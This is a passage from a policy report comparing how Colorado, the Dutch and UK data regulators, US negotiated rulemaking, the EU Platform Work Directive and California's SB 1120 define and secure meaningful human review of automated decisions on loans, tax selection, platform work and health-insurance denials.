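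The Act's "commercially reasonable" standard is the part most likely to determine whether an applicant gets a review. The factors include the harm from the decision and whether it is reversible, the value of looking at the evidence, the cost, and the size of the business. A business that refuses a review must justify the refusal with specific evidence. If the decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic human need, the draft rules presume that review is reasonable unless it is impossible or could not change the outcome. This presumption would help a tenant losing a home but not most people refused a loan.

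The type of review depends on the complaint. Under the August draft, the lender might deal with three refused applicants as follows:

- One finds that someone mistyped their income. They can have the figure corrected and ask for reconsideration, and the lender must then repeat the decision with the right figure.
- Another's file correctly lists a joint debt but omits a court order making an ex-partner pay it. The reviewer would probably have to consider the order and whether it changes the outcome.
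- A third finds nothing wrong in the file and simply thinks the score is unfair. The reviewer may only have to check that the software worked as intended.

The third applicant's treatment follows from the draft's example of a store credit card. A shopper applies at the checkout, the software rejects the application, and a reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and that the shopper's credit score was too low, without looking at the underlying evidence. This keeps down the cost of reviewing small credit decisions, but software can work as intended and still be wrong about someone. The example is also hard to reconcile with the Act's own definition, under which a reviewer considers relevant primary evidence and does not default to the output.

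A lender may take 30 days to explain a refusal and another 45 to finish the review, so an applicant who replies immediately could still wait 75 days. By then, someone else may have bought the house or car. The August draft required businesses to suspend an adverse outcome during the review "where possible". That could keep a tenant at home or an insurance policy in force, but an applicant refused a loan would still be without it during the review.

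The Act may not help people who are refused public benefits by a government office. Public benefits are among the areas it covers, but in its covering letter of 6 October the department took the position that the Act does not apply to state and local governments, and encouraged them to comply voluntarily.

### Whose requests the department met

Business groups got the higher threshold, outside reviewers and permission to use simple software in a review. Crenshaw acknowledged "a number of constructive revisions" in response to the September comments. CCIA had also wanted a presumption that general-purpose tools fall outside the Act where a human keeps full authority, but the department's presumption is in favour of coverage.

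The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA, 2026), which represents financial firms, went further and asked that businesses be allowed to refuse human review of high-volume decisions such as "credit card denials" if they disclosed the criteria behind the refusal. That would have excluded many of the people most likely to need the right, since high volume is the main reason lenders automate. The department kept a case-by-case test. Under the adopted rules, businesses that decline a review still bear the burden of proof, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). SIFMA also argued that using automation to sort out cases for human review should not count as influencing the human's decision. But the presumption covers screening, which makes sense because a person can't correct a refusal that the software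 never passes on.

In July, the privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, which campaigns for children, applauded the department for using its powers to write rules that protect consumers (EPIC, CFA and Fairplay, 2026). The department used those powers, including the optional one over "materially influence", but it chose the version closer to California's, which EPIC had criticised for ignoring people's tendency to rely too much on automated systems. That criticism also applies to Standard 2's rebuttal, since an officer can review a lot of other information and still be swayed by the score. Still, the presumption, the burden of proof and the protection of reviewers were more favourable to applicants than anything in California's adopted definition.

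Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, filed a comment two days before the hearing, which appears in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. Thornhill proposed reasons specific to each decision and records of what reviewers actually considered. Both proposals addressed gaps in the drafts. The October draft had dropped the separate requirement to give the principal reasons for a refusal. Law firms disagreed about what it still required, and one still advised employers to give those reasons. The August draft required records of the evidence "available to the reviewer", which may be much more than the reviewer read.

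Businesses' comments probably had some effect, since the interim draft followed their requests on several specific points soon after they made them. But the comments don't prove why the department made its choices. One of its stated principles was to fit its rules alongside those of other states, which was a reason to choose a standard like California's regardless of who asked for it.

### What the stages gained and the deadline cost

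Because Colorado published both standards in August, supporters of the lower threshold knew from the start of the formal procedure that it was at risk. They had 24 days to influence the interim draft and 76 days to comment in all. Their counterparts in California learned of the change only when the second, shorter comment period opened. The two texts also made the disagreement concrete, since commenters could apply both to the same loan and see which one covered it.

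Offering alternatives also narrows the debate. Both versions used the same presumption, so the public was choosing between two ways to overcome it. A commenter who preferred California's test, or wanted every displayed score to count, had to argue against both. The department could have helped the public choose by estimating how many decisions each version would cover. Crenshaw complained that it had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs. Anyone could ask the state for a cost-benefit analysis, but only within five days of the proposal's publication in the official register, according to *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* from the Colorado Attorney General's Office.

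More rounds also favour people who are paid to follow them. The US Chamber wrote in July, September and October. To do the same, a loan applicant would have had to read a list of questions, a draft, a hearing notice and a revised draft in less than five months. Much of this material was about chatbots.

The deadline of 1 January 2027 made this worse. The department had promised any revised draft by 23 September, 33 days before comments closed, but published it on 6 October, leaving 20 days. It then had 24 days between the hearing and adoption to consider objections to the text, and businesses had 43 days between adoption and the Act's start date. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that tech and banking groups complained at the hearing about the short timetable and possible conflicts with existing laws.

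Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules, or for staged dates. The Act's start date did not change. In its October letter the department offered only to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust. This is reasonable for a small lender still training its reviewer, but it weakens the rules for applicants in the first months. Crenshaw was also right that such a statement does not bind the department later. A later start date would have been better for both sides if the department had used the time to test the draft with a few lenders and applicants who had been refused.

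The department adopted the rules on 19 November. They still needed a formal opinion from the attorney general and publication, and would become final 20 days after publication. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging the Act in federal court. Under a court order in that case, xAI has until 17 December, 28 days after adoption, to ask the court to block the Act, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). The attorney general cannot enforce the Act until 14 days after the court rules on that request. If xAI files near the deadline, businesses will probably get some of the extra time that the department refused them, and applicants will have rights that nobody can yet enforce.

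## Guidance written with the organisations that will use it: the Netherlands and the United Kingdom

The agencies in California and Colorado could decide how far their rules reached, because the law let them set the influence threshold. A European data protection authority cannot rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR, but it can explain what "meaningful" human involvement takes in an ordinary office, where a reviewer has a screen, a queue of files and a manager. The law doesn't specify this, and the people who run such offices know more about it than a regulator's lawyers do. The Dutch and British authorities therefore each drafted guidance and asked the organisations that would use it to respond.

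### The Dutch draft

The Dutch authority opened its consultation on 6 March 2025 and gave people a month to reply by email. It wanted the guidance to fit practice, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultation meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decision making* (2025). In the draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), it asked above all what makes reviewers' work easier, what obstacles they face and how they work with the algorithm. The authority had based the draft on the European guidelines of 2017, academic research, some court decisions and its own staff's experience, and had discussed it with other European authorities.

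The draft has four parts, each with examples and a list of questions for organisations to ask themselves.

| Part | What an organisation should examine | An example from the draft |
|---|---|---|
| People | Whether reviewers can use information the algorithm lacks, apply their own judgement and understand roughly how the algorithm works | Software flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late; a reviewer notices a dentist's appointment |
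| Technology and design | How the screen, the order of the information and routine influence reviewers | A risk score shown in red suggests fraud where there may be none |
| Process | When the reviewer comes in, how much time they have and whether they are free to disagree | A manager sees that an alert concerns the wrong employee but has never learned how to correct the system |
| Governance | Who is responsible, how reviewers are trained and whether anyone tests the review | The organisation plants misleading outputs to see whether reviewers catch them |

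The part on design covers matters that the American rules barely address. The authority points out that if software lists people alphabetically by town, someone from Amsterdam may be more likely to face an investigation than someone from Zoetermeer. It suggests adding random cases that the algorithm did not select, so that reviewers can't assume every file is suspicious. It also suggests having reviewers decide some cases before they see the algorithm's output, which is close to what Colorado's Standard 1 would have rewarded.

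The draft is less helpful on when a decision counts as solely automated. The authority treats meaningful involvement as a matter of degree. The less time a reviewer has, the less meaningful the involvement, and no particular number of minutes is right for every process. That is true, but under Article 22 a decision either is solely automated or is not. The lender introduced earlier, whose officer spends 90 seconds on each file, could work through all the draft's questions and find several weaknesses. The officer sees the score first, may have no way to correct a mistyped income and has no time to ring the applicant. But the lender could not work out from the draft how many such weaknesses would make its loan decisions solely automated.

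The authority didn't set a minimum time per file because, if it had chosen five minutes, many organisations would have given every file exactly five minutes, including those that needed twenty. It called the document a tool and stressed that it was "not a checklist". But an organisation that wants to know whether it is breaking the law will still find that frustrating.

### What respondents raised

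Public bodies, companies and academics were among those who replied, and many wanted more certainty than the draft gave. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' five-page summary of the responses, *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), they asked for clear definitions of the other terms in Article 22, such as "decision", and asked what legal status the guidance had.

Some respondents also thought that human involvement could never be meaningful if an algorithm found complex patterns in data and nobody could explain its reasoning in terms people understand. The authority had left this open in the draft because it thought new techniques might provide enough insight. If the respondents are right, a bank with such a model can't avoid Article 22 by adding a reviewer, however good the reviewer is. That seems too strict as a general rule. An officer who reads the payslips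 and reaches a decision before seeing the score has made a real decision, even if nobody can explain the score. The respondents' rule makes more sense for a reviewer whose only job is to check the output, because that reviewer has nothing to check it against.

Several respondents asked how an organisation can avoid making the reviewer responsible for the whole process. They warned that errors often result from choices made higher up, and that the reviewer's presence can legitimise a system while making it harder to hold anyone to account. Green makes the same argument, and the authority had already written that responsibility should not rest with the reviewer alone. Respondents also suggested that large organisations name a senior person who answers for the process, and train managers as well as reviewers. Training managers is a good idea because they set the targets that leave reviewers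 with 90 seconds.

Some respondents wanted people involved earlier, so that the reviewer never receives a finished decision from the algorithm. In the draft, the authority accepted that a check at the end is worth less, because the decision has in effect been made by then, but thought that a thorough analysis could still count. The respondents' approach would be easier to inspect, since an inspector could check whether the screen displays the word "refuse". But a supplier could easily evade it by replacing "refuse" with "38 out of 100" and changing nothing else.

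One proposal was to let reviewers record that they disagree with the algorithm, so that an outside inspector can reconstruct how a decision was made. The draft contains a warning against this from the Polish job centres, where the handbook told advisers that the system recorded every change they made. The advisers rarely went against the algorithm because they feared punishment. An organisation could avoid singling out dissent by recording reasons for agreement too. If the lender's officer needs ten minutes to justify each of the year's 300 departures from the score, that takes 50 hours. A 20-second note on all 10,000 files would take about 56 hours, and disagreeing would take no longer than agreeing. Many of the notes would probably be worthless, but an inspector could use a run of identical ones to decide where to look.

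Respondents also added to the draft's account of automation bias by describing a selective form, in which a reviewer follows the algorithm for one group of people and uses their own judgement for another. The usual measure of review, the share of outputs that reviewers reject, would miss this. Suppose 2,000 of the lender's 10,000 applicants belong to an ethnic minority. The officer departs from the score 290 times among the other 8,000 applicants (3.6%) and 10 times among the minority applicants (0.5%). The overall rate is still 3%, the same as if the officer had departed from the score equally often for both groups. The lender would need data on ethnicity to find the difference, and the GDPR makes such data difficult to use.

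Respondents also asked whether an organisation that buys a system can demand changes to it or must accept the developer's choices. Advice to let reviewers correct the data is of little use to an employer whose software doesn't allow corrections.

The consultation set out to collect insights from practice, but the authority's summary contains little about how offices work. Respondents supplied examples from their work, and one sent a step-by-step plan for organising human involvement, but the authority mentions these without describing them. It names no respondents and gives no numbers beyond "several" and "a few", so a reader can't tell whether a request came from a bank or from a critic of banks. One organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), published its own response, in which it wrote that intervention must be "active, informed, empowered, and accountable". Few people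 would disagree with that, and the drafters would have learned more from someone who could describe ordinary work in a claims department.

### From the draft to the July text

The authority published its final text in July 2025, keeping the four parts but not adding the requested definitions. In *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens acknowledges that the document does not settle when an outcome is a "decision" or substantially affects someone, and promises further work on the law's other key concepts. Some of that work has followed. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* describes a later draft on what organisations must tell people when explaining an automated decision.

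The clearest addition is AI literacy, which several respondents had asked for and the draft did not mention. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* lists it among the final text's expectations of reviewers. The change may be small in practice, because the draft already called for reviewers to understand roughly how the algorithm worked and included a question about whether they knew basic statistics.

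Just over two weeks after the new guidance was published, the authority relied on it in a letter to the Dutch tax administration. The letter's annexes, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), restate when human involvement is meaningful, which gives a further indication of the position the authority reached.

| What respondents raised | March draft | After the consultation |
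|---|---|---|
| Definitions of "decision" and "significantly affected" | Outside its scope | Still outside, with further work promised |
| AI literacy | Not mentioned | Expected of reviewers |
| Systems nobody can explain | Reviewers need a general understanding | The August letter still asks for an understanding in outline |
| Involvement earlier in the process | A final check is worth less but can count | Timing is still a factor |
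| Recording disagreement | Organisations can track how often reviewers reject outputs | Override rates are still a suggested measure |
| Blame shifting to reviewers | The organisation keeps ultimate responsibility | Documented governance policies are still expected |
| Legal status | A tool, not a checklist | Practical help, which the authority then cited in a supervisory letter |

In most rows the authority's position looks much the same before and after the consultation. Digital Policy Alert's one-paragraph summary is too short to include smaller changes, such as a new question about how reviewers record their doubts. Still, the Dutch government gives the consultation too much credit when it describes the guidelines as "the result of a public consultation" in Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), because the structure and most of the main ideas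 were there before anyone replied.

Respondents also learned little about why the Dutch authority accepted or refused their ideas. Its summary lists their points without replies. The California agency gave written answers, and although some were unconvincing, critics could see the reasoning and challenge it. A short table of requests, decisions and reasons would have taken the Dutch authority perhaps a few days.

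### What the guidance meant for the tax office

The August letter gave a practical answer to the question about legal status. The tax administration uses more than 100 tools, the oldest from the mid-1990s, to select tax returns and other cases for extra attention. It had told the authority that people were involved with more than three quarters of these tools. Almost 15% had no human involvement, and for a few nobody knew whether there was any.

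The authority did not consider the first figure sufficient and told the administration to find out whether the involvement was meaningful. It said staff must have all the relevant information, including anything the taxpayer can add, and must understand in outline how the tool selects cases. They must also be able to go against the tool, and do so when necessary. If time pressure or a confusing system hinders them, the decision may still count as solely automated.

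That would be serious for a tax office, which generally can't rely on contract or consent to justify automated decisions. If a tool profiles people and nobody is meaningfully involved before the consequences take effect, the administration needs specific legislation or has to change the process. The authority asked for a plan, by 1 December 2025, to check all the tools. In little more than two weeks, guidance that the authority had presented as practical help had become part of the standard for a large government department, so an organisation would have been wrong to skip the consultation because the document wasn't binding.

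The letter also gives the authority's plainest test of meaningful human involvement, which is whether a person's assessment, rather than the computer's, determines the consequences. This test is about the reviewer's influence on the decision, as was California's November draft, whereas most of the guidance is about the reviewer's knowledge, time and authority.

Practitioners also noticed that the authority uses "human intervention" both for a person's part in making a decision and for the review that someone can request afterwards. The tax administration preferred to call the first a "human contribution", but the authority kept its term. The suggestion was sensible, because an official who confuses the two might think that a right of appeal makes an automated decision lawful. The authority had to explain in the same letter that it does not.

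### The UK's new provisions

In Britain the occasion for new guidance was a new law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with four articles, in force since February 2026:

- Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement.
- Article 22B keeps stricter conditions for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.
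- Article 22C requires organisations to tell people about solely automated decisions that significantly affect them, and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.
- Article 22D lets the Secretary of State, a government minister, define what counts as meaningful human involvement.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that most automated credit decisions in the UK are now lawful by default, as long as the lender provides the safeguards in Article 22C. A UK lender that claims its officer is meaningfully involved mainly avoids having to offer those safeguards, whereas in the EU the same claim can keep a lender clear of a prohibition. This should make the claim less tempting in the UK, but critics cited in *Unequal Uncertainty* still expect the law to encourage token involvement.

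The Act also limited the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" to decisions under Article 22C. If the officer's 90 seconds count as meaningful human involvement, a refused applicant loses that right as well as the four safeguards.

The minister's power affects how much effort to put into a consultation on guidance, because regulations under Article 22D bind organisations and guidance usually doesn't. If a minister decided that a brief look at a score was enough, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) would have to rewrite its guidance to match, whatever practitioners had told it. A minister could also set a higher standard than the ICO felt able to. Either way, the people who responded to the ICO would have to make their case again to someone else.

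### What the ICO asked and what it learned

The ICO published its draft guidance on 31 March 2026 and took responses until 29 May. It aimed the draft at data protection officers, compliance staff and the technical staff who oversee automated systems, but also welcomed submissions from the public (ICO, 2026). The questionnaire asked for views on the draft, respondents' experience, and the costs and benefits to their organisation. The ICO planned to update its plain-language guidance for the public later, so a refused applicant who wanted to comment in April had to read a document written for compliance professionals. As of June, the ICO had not published the final version.

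The draft came with an assessment of its likely effects, the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). The ICO concluded that organisations were unsure what the law required and that their oversight varied widely. In one survey it cited, 84% of organisations using AI said they checked automated outputs, but only 67% reported significant checking. In another survey, 91% of adults were concerned that computers would increasingly make important decisions about them without human involvement.

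In 2024, only 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data reported using automated decision-making, though 10% of the largest did. The ICO noted that many organisations describe their systems as "decision support" instead, and inferred that true automated decision-making is rare because people remain involved. But that inference relies on organisations describing their systems correctly, and many of the roughly 30 employers who had told the ICO how they used automation were making solely automated decisions without realising it. If this is common, the 1% figure is probably too low, because some businesses don't understand the definition.

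An employer could easily make this mistake. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and software ranks them. A recruiter reads the top 100 applications carefully, interviews ten people and hires one. The employer believes that a person makes its hiring decisions. That is true for the 100, but the software decided on the other 900 and nobody reviewed those decisions. In a survey, this employer would say that it doesn't use automated decision-making and that it checks the software's outputs.

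The figures for finance have a similar problem. The ICO reported that 55% of financial firms' uses of AI involved automated decision-making but only 2% of those were fully autonomous. The ICO's own definition of automated decision-making covers only decisions without meaningful human involvement, so the 55% must use a much wider one. These figures don't show how many loan decisions the guidance will affect.

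Two of the draft guidance's main purposes are to tell organisations how to recognise a solely automated decision and to explain what makes human involvement meaningful. The first is more urgent for the employer above, because advice on training the recruiter doesn't help the 900 people whose applications the recruiter never opens.

### EPIC's objection

EPIC (2026), the American privacy group that had criticised California's definition, told the ICO that the draft's scope was far too narrow because it covered only significant decisions with no meaningful human involvement. EPIC feared this would leave a "massive loophole" where a person simply acts on the machine's conclusion, for example by pressing a button.

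The objection is only partly right about the law. A person who presses a button without considering anything is not meaningfully involved, so the decision still counts as solely automated and the safeguards apply. The ICO also can't widen a scope that Parliament set. But the objection is stronger as a prediction of what will happen, because each organisation decides for itself whether its reviewer counts. Many of the employers the ICO heard from had got this wrong without trying to evade the rules, and one that was trying could do so easily. The ICO could bring practice closer to the law by including several examples of reviewers who only press a button and stating that none of them counts.

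EPIC also argued that the ICO had underestimated how hard it is for people to fight a wrong decision. They have to find the right procedure, gather evidence and wait, perhaps without housing or food. Some decisions can't be undone. If one of the 900 rejected applicants successfully contests the decision, someone else may already have the job. This is a good argument for involving a person before the decision takes effect, but Article 22C provides human intervention only as a safeguard that people can request. The ICO's questionnaire asked about costs and benefits "to your organisation", so a rejected applicant would have struggled to report the effects of six months without work.

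### Asking for opinions and studying practice

The Dutch authority mostly asked people what they thought of a text, while the ICO also had evidence of what employers were doing. Comments are good for finding unclear terms, missing questions and disagreements of principle, but they can't reveal a mistake that the commenter doesn't know about. An employer that wrongly believes its decisions are outside the rules has no reason to comment.

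On the day it opened the consultation, the Dutch authority also asked the tax administration for information about its selection tools. It learned from the answers how many tools ran without human involvement and that fewer than 10% had been through a privacy assessment. Nothing in the summary of the consultation is as specific. But the administration was describing its own tools, and "human involvement" in its answers could mean anything from a full audit to a click.

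*Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* examines how Dutch public bodies use tools that select people or cases for checks. The researchers surveyed a network of public service providers and held group discussions with eleven organisations. Nearly all of the eleven took it for granted that a person was involved. One participant conceded that this could mean just adding initials, in which case "you" are still doing what the computer decides. The participants were discussing advice the authority gave in 2024, before its guidance, but the guidance covers the practices they described.

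Anyone drafting it would have benefited from knowing about two of those practices. In one organisation, checkers also received randomly chosen files, at considerable expense. Its staff had reasoned that if a good risk profile sends checkers only offenders, they will come to believe that people in general tend to offend. This is a practical reason for including the random cases that the authority recommended. Other organisations withheld the decision tree behind a selection from staff so that they would judge the file without prejudice. That conflicts with the authority's view that reviewers should understand how the algorithm reaches its results. A drafter who knew of the conflict could meet both concerns by having reviewers learn in training how the tool works in general, but find out why it selected a particular file only after they had formed a view.

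The study also has limits. Only 36 of the 86 members who were sent the survey completed it, and the researchers treated the results as indicative. The people in the group discussions had helped to develop, introduce or use the tools, and were describing their own employer's process in front of colleagues. Even so, someone explaining how a process works may mention the initials, which they would probably leave out of a formal response to a regulator.

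However, studying practice gives practitioners less say. If a researcher finds that a reviewer spends 90 seconds on each file, the regulator decides what that means, and the reviewer has no chance to argue that a file deserves five minutes. It would therefore make sense to study practice before drafting and to invite comments afterwards, when people can dispute the conclusions. The study need not take long, since one official could spend two days with reviewers in each of 12 offices in about five working weeks.

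The Dutch draft advises organisations to go through the process with a reviewer, look at what appears on the screen and time several cases, using invented files if necessary. A regulator that did the same would hear from the reviewers themselves, and not only from the compliance departments that usually answer consultations. However, a reviewer whose manager is nearby has good reason to keep quiet about targets, and would probably speak more freely through a union.

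## Rules negotiated with workers and professions

Besides speaking for reviewers, a union can in some settings refuse to agree to a rule, which makes the process a negotiation rather than a consultation. In a consultation, the rule-maker may change a great deal in response to what it hears, but it can adopt the text without anyone else's agreement. Canada's government, for example, consults public service unions about its directive but doesn't need their consent.

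The value of that power depends on what happens if the parties fail to agree. A union that refuses has gained little more than a chance to comment if the employer can then impose its own version. If the employer can't use the software until the union agrees, the union can ask for a lot, possibly in ways that harm the people the software makes decisions about.

### Negotiated rule-making in the United States

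Congress endorsed a formal version of this for federal agencies in the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990. It adds a negotiation before the ordinary public comment procedure:

1. The agency announces that it intends to negotiate. It sets up a committee of its own staff and people from regulated firms, trade associations, citizens' groups and other affected organisations.
2. A facilitator, whom the committee must approve, runs the meetings, which are open to the public.
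3. The committee tries to reach consensus on a draft. Consensus means unanimity, unless the members unanimously agree to settle for less.
4. If they succeed, the agency normally publishes the draft as its proposed rule, and anyone can comment on it.
5. The agency adopts a final rule.

The committee's agreement does not bind the agency (Congressional Research Service, 2006). If a member refuses to agree, the agency can write the rule itself, so a debt charity on such a committee could block consensus but not the rule. The charity would still have some leverage, because its refusal would waste the months that the agency and the lenders had spent negotiating.

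The main attraction of negotiation over public comment is that members can trade concessions. With the lender in the earlier examples, a debt charity could accept unreviewed approvals if the loan officer spends the time saved on refusals. The charity would be unwise to offer that concession in a public comment, because it couldn't be sure of getting anything in return.

### Whether negotiation saved time or prevented lawsuits

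Supporters promised that negotiated rules would be quicker to write and that fewer people would challenge them in court. Coglianese (1997) tested both claims in *Assessing Consensus*. He found that agencies had completed 35 negotiated rules, which took an average of 835 days from the announcement of the negotiation to the final rule. The times ranged from 179 days, for a rule on drawbridges over the Chicago River, to nearly seven years, for a rule on protecting farmworkers from pesticides, during which one party left the talks.

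To find out whether that was fast, Coglianese looked at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had negotiated more rules than any other agency. An earlier study by Kerwin and Furlong had found that negotiation saved 11 months there, but it included only four negotiated rules.

| EPA rules | Number | Average days | Median days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerwin and Furlong's sample of the agency's more substantial rules | 150 | 1,108 | 872 |
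| Kerwin and Furlong's negotiated rules | 4 | 778 | 868 |
| All completed negotiated rules | 12 | 1,013 | 777 |
| The same 12 plus three unfinished ones, if those had ended in December 1996 | 15 | 1,129 | 1,104 |

With all 12 rules included, the average saving falls to about three months, and even that may result from how the studies measured time. Coglianese started counting at the public announcement, while Kerwin and Furlong used internal files that recorded earlier work. For the four rules that both studies covered, his method gave an average more than four months shorter than theirs. Negotiation also required more concentrated work from everyone involved, which a count of days doesn't measure.

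Opponents challenged six of the 12 negotiated EPA rules in court, a higher rate than for the agency's rules overall, according to the Coglianese abstract. This casts doubt on the claim that negotiation largely prevents lawsuits, though 12 rules are too few to show that it causes them.

Philip Harter, a longtime advocate of the method, called these findings "meaningless", but Coglianese has the stronger argument about time. Harter objected that if an agency had already proposed a rule before the talks began, official notices make the negotiation look longer than it was. Coglianese replied that he had counted time only from when the agency announced the negotiation. Harter also pointed out that a new clean air law had delayed one of the 12 rules. Coglianese accepted this, but noted that new laws delay ordinary rules too.

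Harter's more important reply was that negotiated rules are better, however long they take. If negotiation produced a rule that gave reviewers enough time to do their job, it would be worth a few extra months. *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* also defends the method on wider grounds, using a later study of EPA negotiations by Kerwin and Langbein, and argues that it makes rules more legitimate. That is plausible for people who sat on the committee, but it is less clear why a refused applicant would find a rule more legitimate because a lender and a charity had agreed to it.

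None of the 35 rules was about AI-assisted decisions; they covered subjects such as woodstoves, student loans and asbestos in schools. California and Colorado did not use the procedure for their recent rules either, and the federal act doesn't apply to state agencies. Colorado's invited working group was the nearest equivalent, though it wrote a proposal for the legislature.

The environmental record may also be a poor guide, because parties to a dispute over woodstove emissions can settle on a numerical limit. A committee arguing about human involvement could agree on the word "meaningful" because each side expects to interpret it differently, which would postpone the disagreement until the first enforcement case.

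### The EU's rules on platform work

Negotiation has a longer history in workplaces, where employers and unions bargain over pay and conditions. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, extends that relationship to decisions made by software. It covers companies that organise work through an app or website, such as food delivery and ride-hailing firms.

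Article 10 of the directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a person's account or contract, and any other decision that does equivalent harm. Software may still recommend a suspension. But the directive covers systems that "take or support" decisions, so a platform can't avoid the directive's other duties by adding a person to the process, as it might under Article 22 of the GDPR.

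Article 10's weak point is that it does not define what taking a decision involves. It requires the people who oversee the systems to have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and protects them from dismissal or discipline for doing their job. It doesn't clearly extend these requirements to the employee who signs the suspensions. If a platform's software flags 400 accounts a month, one person spending a minute on each could approve every suspension in under seven hours.

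A courier who loses an account must get written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Under Article 11, people can also ask for a review of any significant decision that the software made or supported, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. The platform must also provide a trained contact person who can discuss the decision, though the word "human" appears only in the article's heading.

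If the decision infringed the courier's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks "of the adoption of the decision". If "the decision" here means the original one, a courier who waits a week before asking for a review could get a reply that is on time but arrives after the deadline for correction. National laws could fix this by counting the two weeks from the courier's request.

### What workers' representatives can do

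At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how individual decisions by their systems affect people, "with the involvement of workers' representatives". The representatives receive the results. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or an infringement of someone's rights, the platform must take the steps needed to prevent a repeat, such as changing the system or no longer using it. Few other rules on human involvement give the people affected a regular part in checking whether the rules work.

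Platforms must also inform and consult the representatives before introducing or substantially changing such a system. The representatives can bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for one if the cost is proportionate. This makes the consultation more equal, but the platform can still go ahead over the representatives' objections.

Some national laws go further. In Germany, an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. The directive does not give governments grounds to reduce such existing powers.

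The requirement for a human decision protects couriers whether or not they are employees, but representatives of self-employed couriers have no right to take part in the evaluation or to be consulted about new systems. These representatives can obtain the results and, where national law allows, request a review on a courier's behalf. The directive creates a presumption of employment where a platform directs and controls the work. *A window of opportunity at risk* argues that Germany's debate about the directive has increasingly narrowed to legal status, at the expense of its rules on algorithms. Status also affects how those rules apply, because it determines whether a courier's representatives can take part in the evaluation.

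Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* (2026) reports that all but four missed the deadline. An Italian version of the story, Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Eight states, including Germany, had not published a draft by late November, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* (2026). Employers' groups have asked the European Commission to rewrite parts of the directive, and Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are waiting to see whether the Commission will.

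The delay matters because couriers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their own country has passed a law to implement it. It also means there is no evidence yet on whether the two-yearly evaluations change anything.

### What a collective agreement can add

A collective agreement is a contract between a union and an employer or group of employers. The directive requires governments to encourage collective bargaining, and Article 28 allows agreements to set more specific rules on explanations, oversight and review. It also lets governments allow agreements that depart from the directive's consultation rules, as long as they respect workers' overall protection. It doesn't let agreements depart from the requirement for a human decision, so a union can't give up that requirement in exchange for higher pay.

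For the platform with 400 flagged accounts a month, a union could ask for terms such as these:

- the decision-maker must hear the courier's side before suspending the account, except where someone is in danger;
- each case gets at least 20 minutes, and managers may not set targets for the number of suspensions;
- the courier receives average earnings if an urgent suspension turns out to be wrong.

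Twenty minutes a case comes to 133 hours a month, slightly less than one full-time job. The Dutch regulator set no minimum time for organisations in general, but a union and a platform have only one process to consider, so they can choose a figure and change it in the next agreement.

Enforcement is probably the greater advantage. A decision-maker who gets only five minutes a case knows that the employer has broken the agreement, and the union can complain without waiting for a regulator or naming the employee.

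### How California came to require a clinician

Professions can seek similar terms through legislation. California's SB 1120 of 2024 covers utilization review, in which a health insurer can refuse to pay for treatment a doctor has requested if it decides the treatment isn't medically necessary. A lawsuit filed in 2023 accused UnitedHealth of using an algorithm to cut off payment for elderly patients' rehabilitation too early.

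The California Medical Association, which represents about 50,000 doctors, sponsored the bill. In California a sponsor is an outside organisation that promotes a bill, while a legislator, here Senator Josh Becker, introduces it. The requirement for a human changed considerably on the way through:

| Version | What it required |
|---|---|
| 13 February, as introduced | A licensed physician supervises AI tools that inform decisions to approve, modify or deny care |
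| 20 June | A physician or other competent provider, in the same or a similar specialty as the one requesting care, makes any decision to deny, delay or modify it |
| 2 July, committee amendments | The same, without the requirement for a matching specialty |
| Final text, signed on 28 September | Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity; only a licensed physician or other competent licensed professional may determine necessity |

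The California Legislature's *SB 1120* (2024) first called for a supervisor, who might never have looked at an individual file. The final version requires a clinician to decide each case after considering the requesting provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

Three insurers' associations opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. In a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1120* (2024), they argued that insurers did not use these tools in isolation, that the law already required a competent professional, and that patients could already seek independent medical review. They objected mainly to the requirement that reviewers have a matching specialty, which they said would limit who could review and raise costs. They asked legislators to delete the whole paragraph containing that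 requirement, which also required a clinician. This may be why the committee's summary describes them as opposing clinicians' final approval in general.

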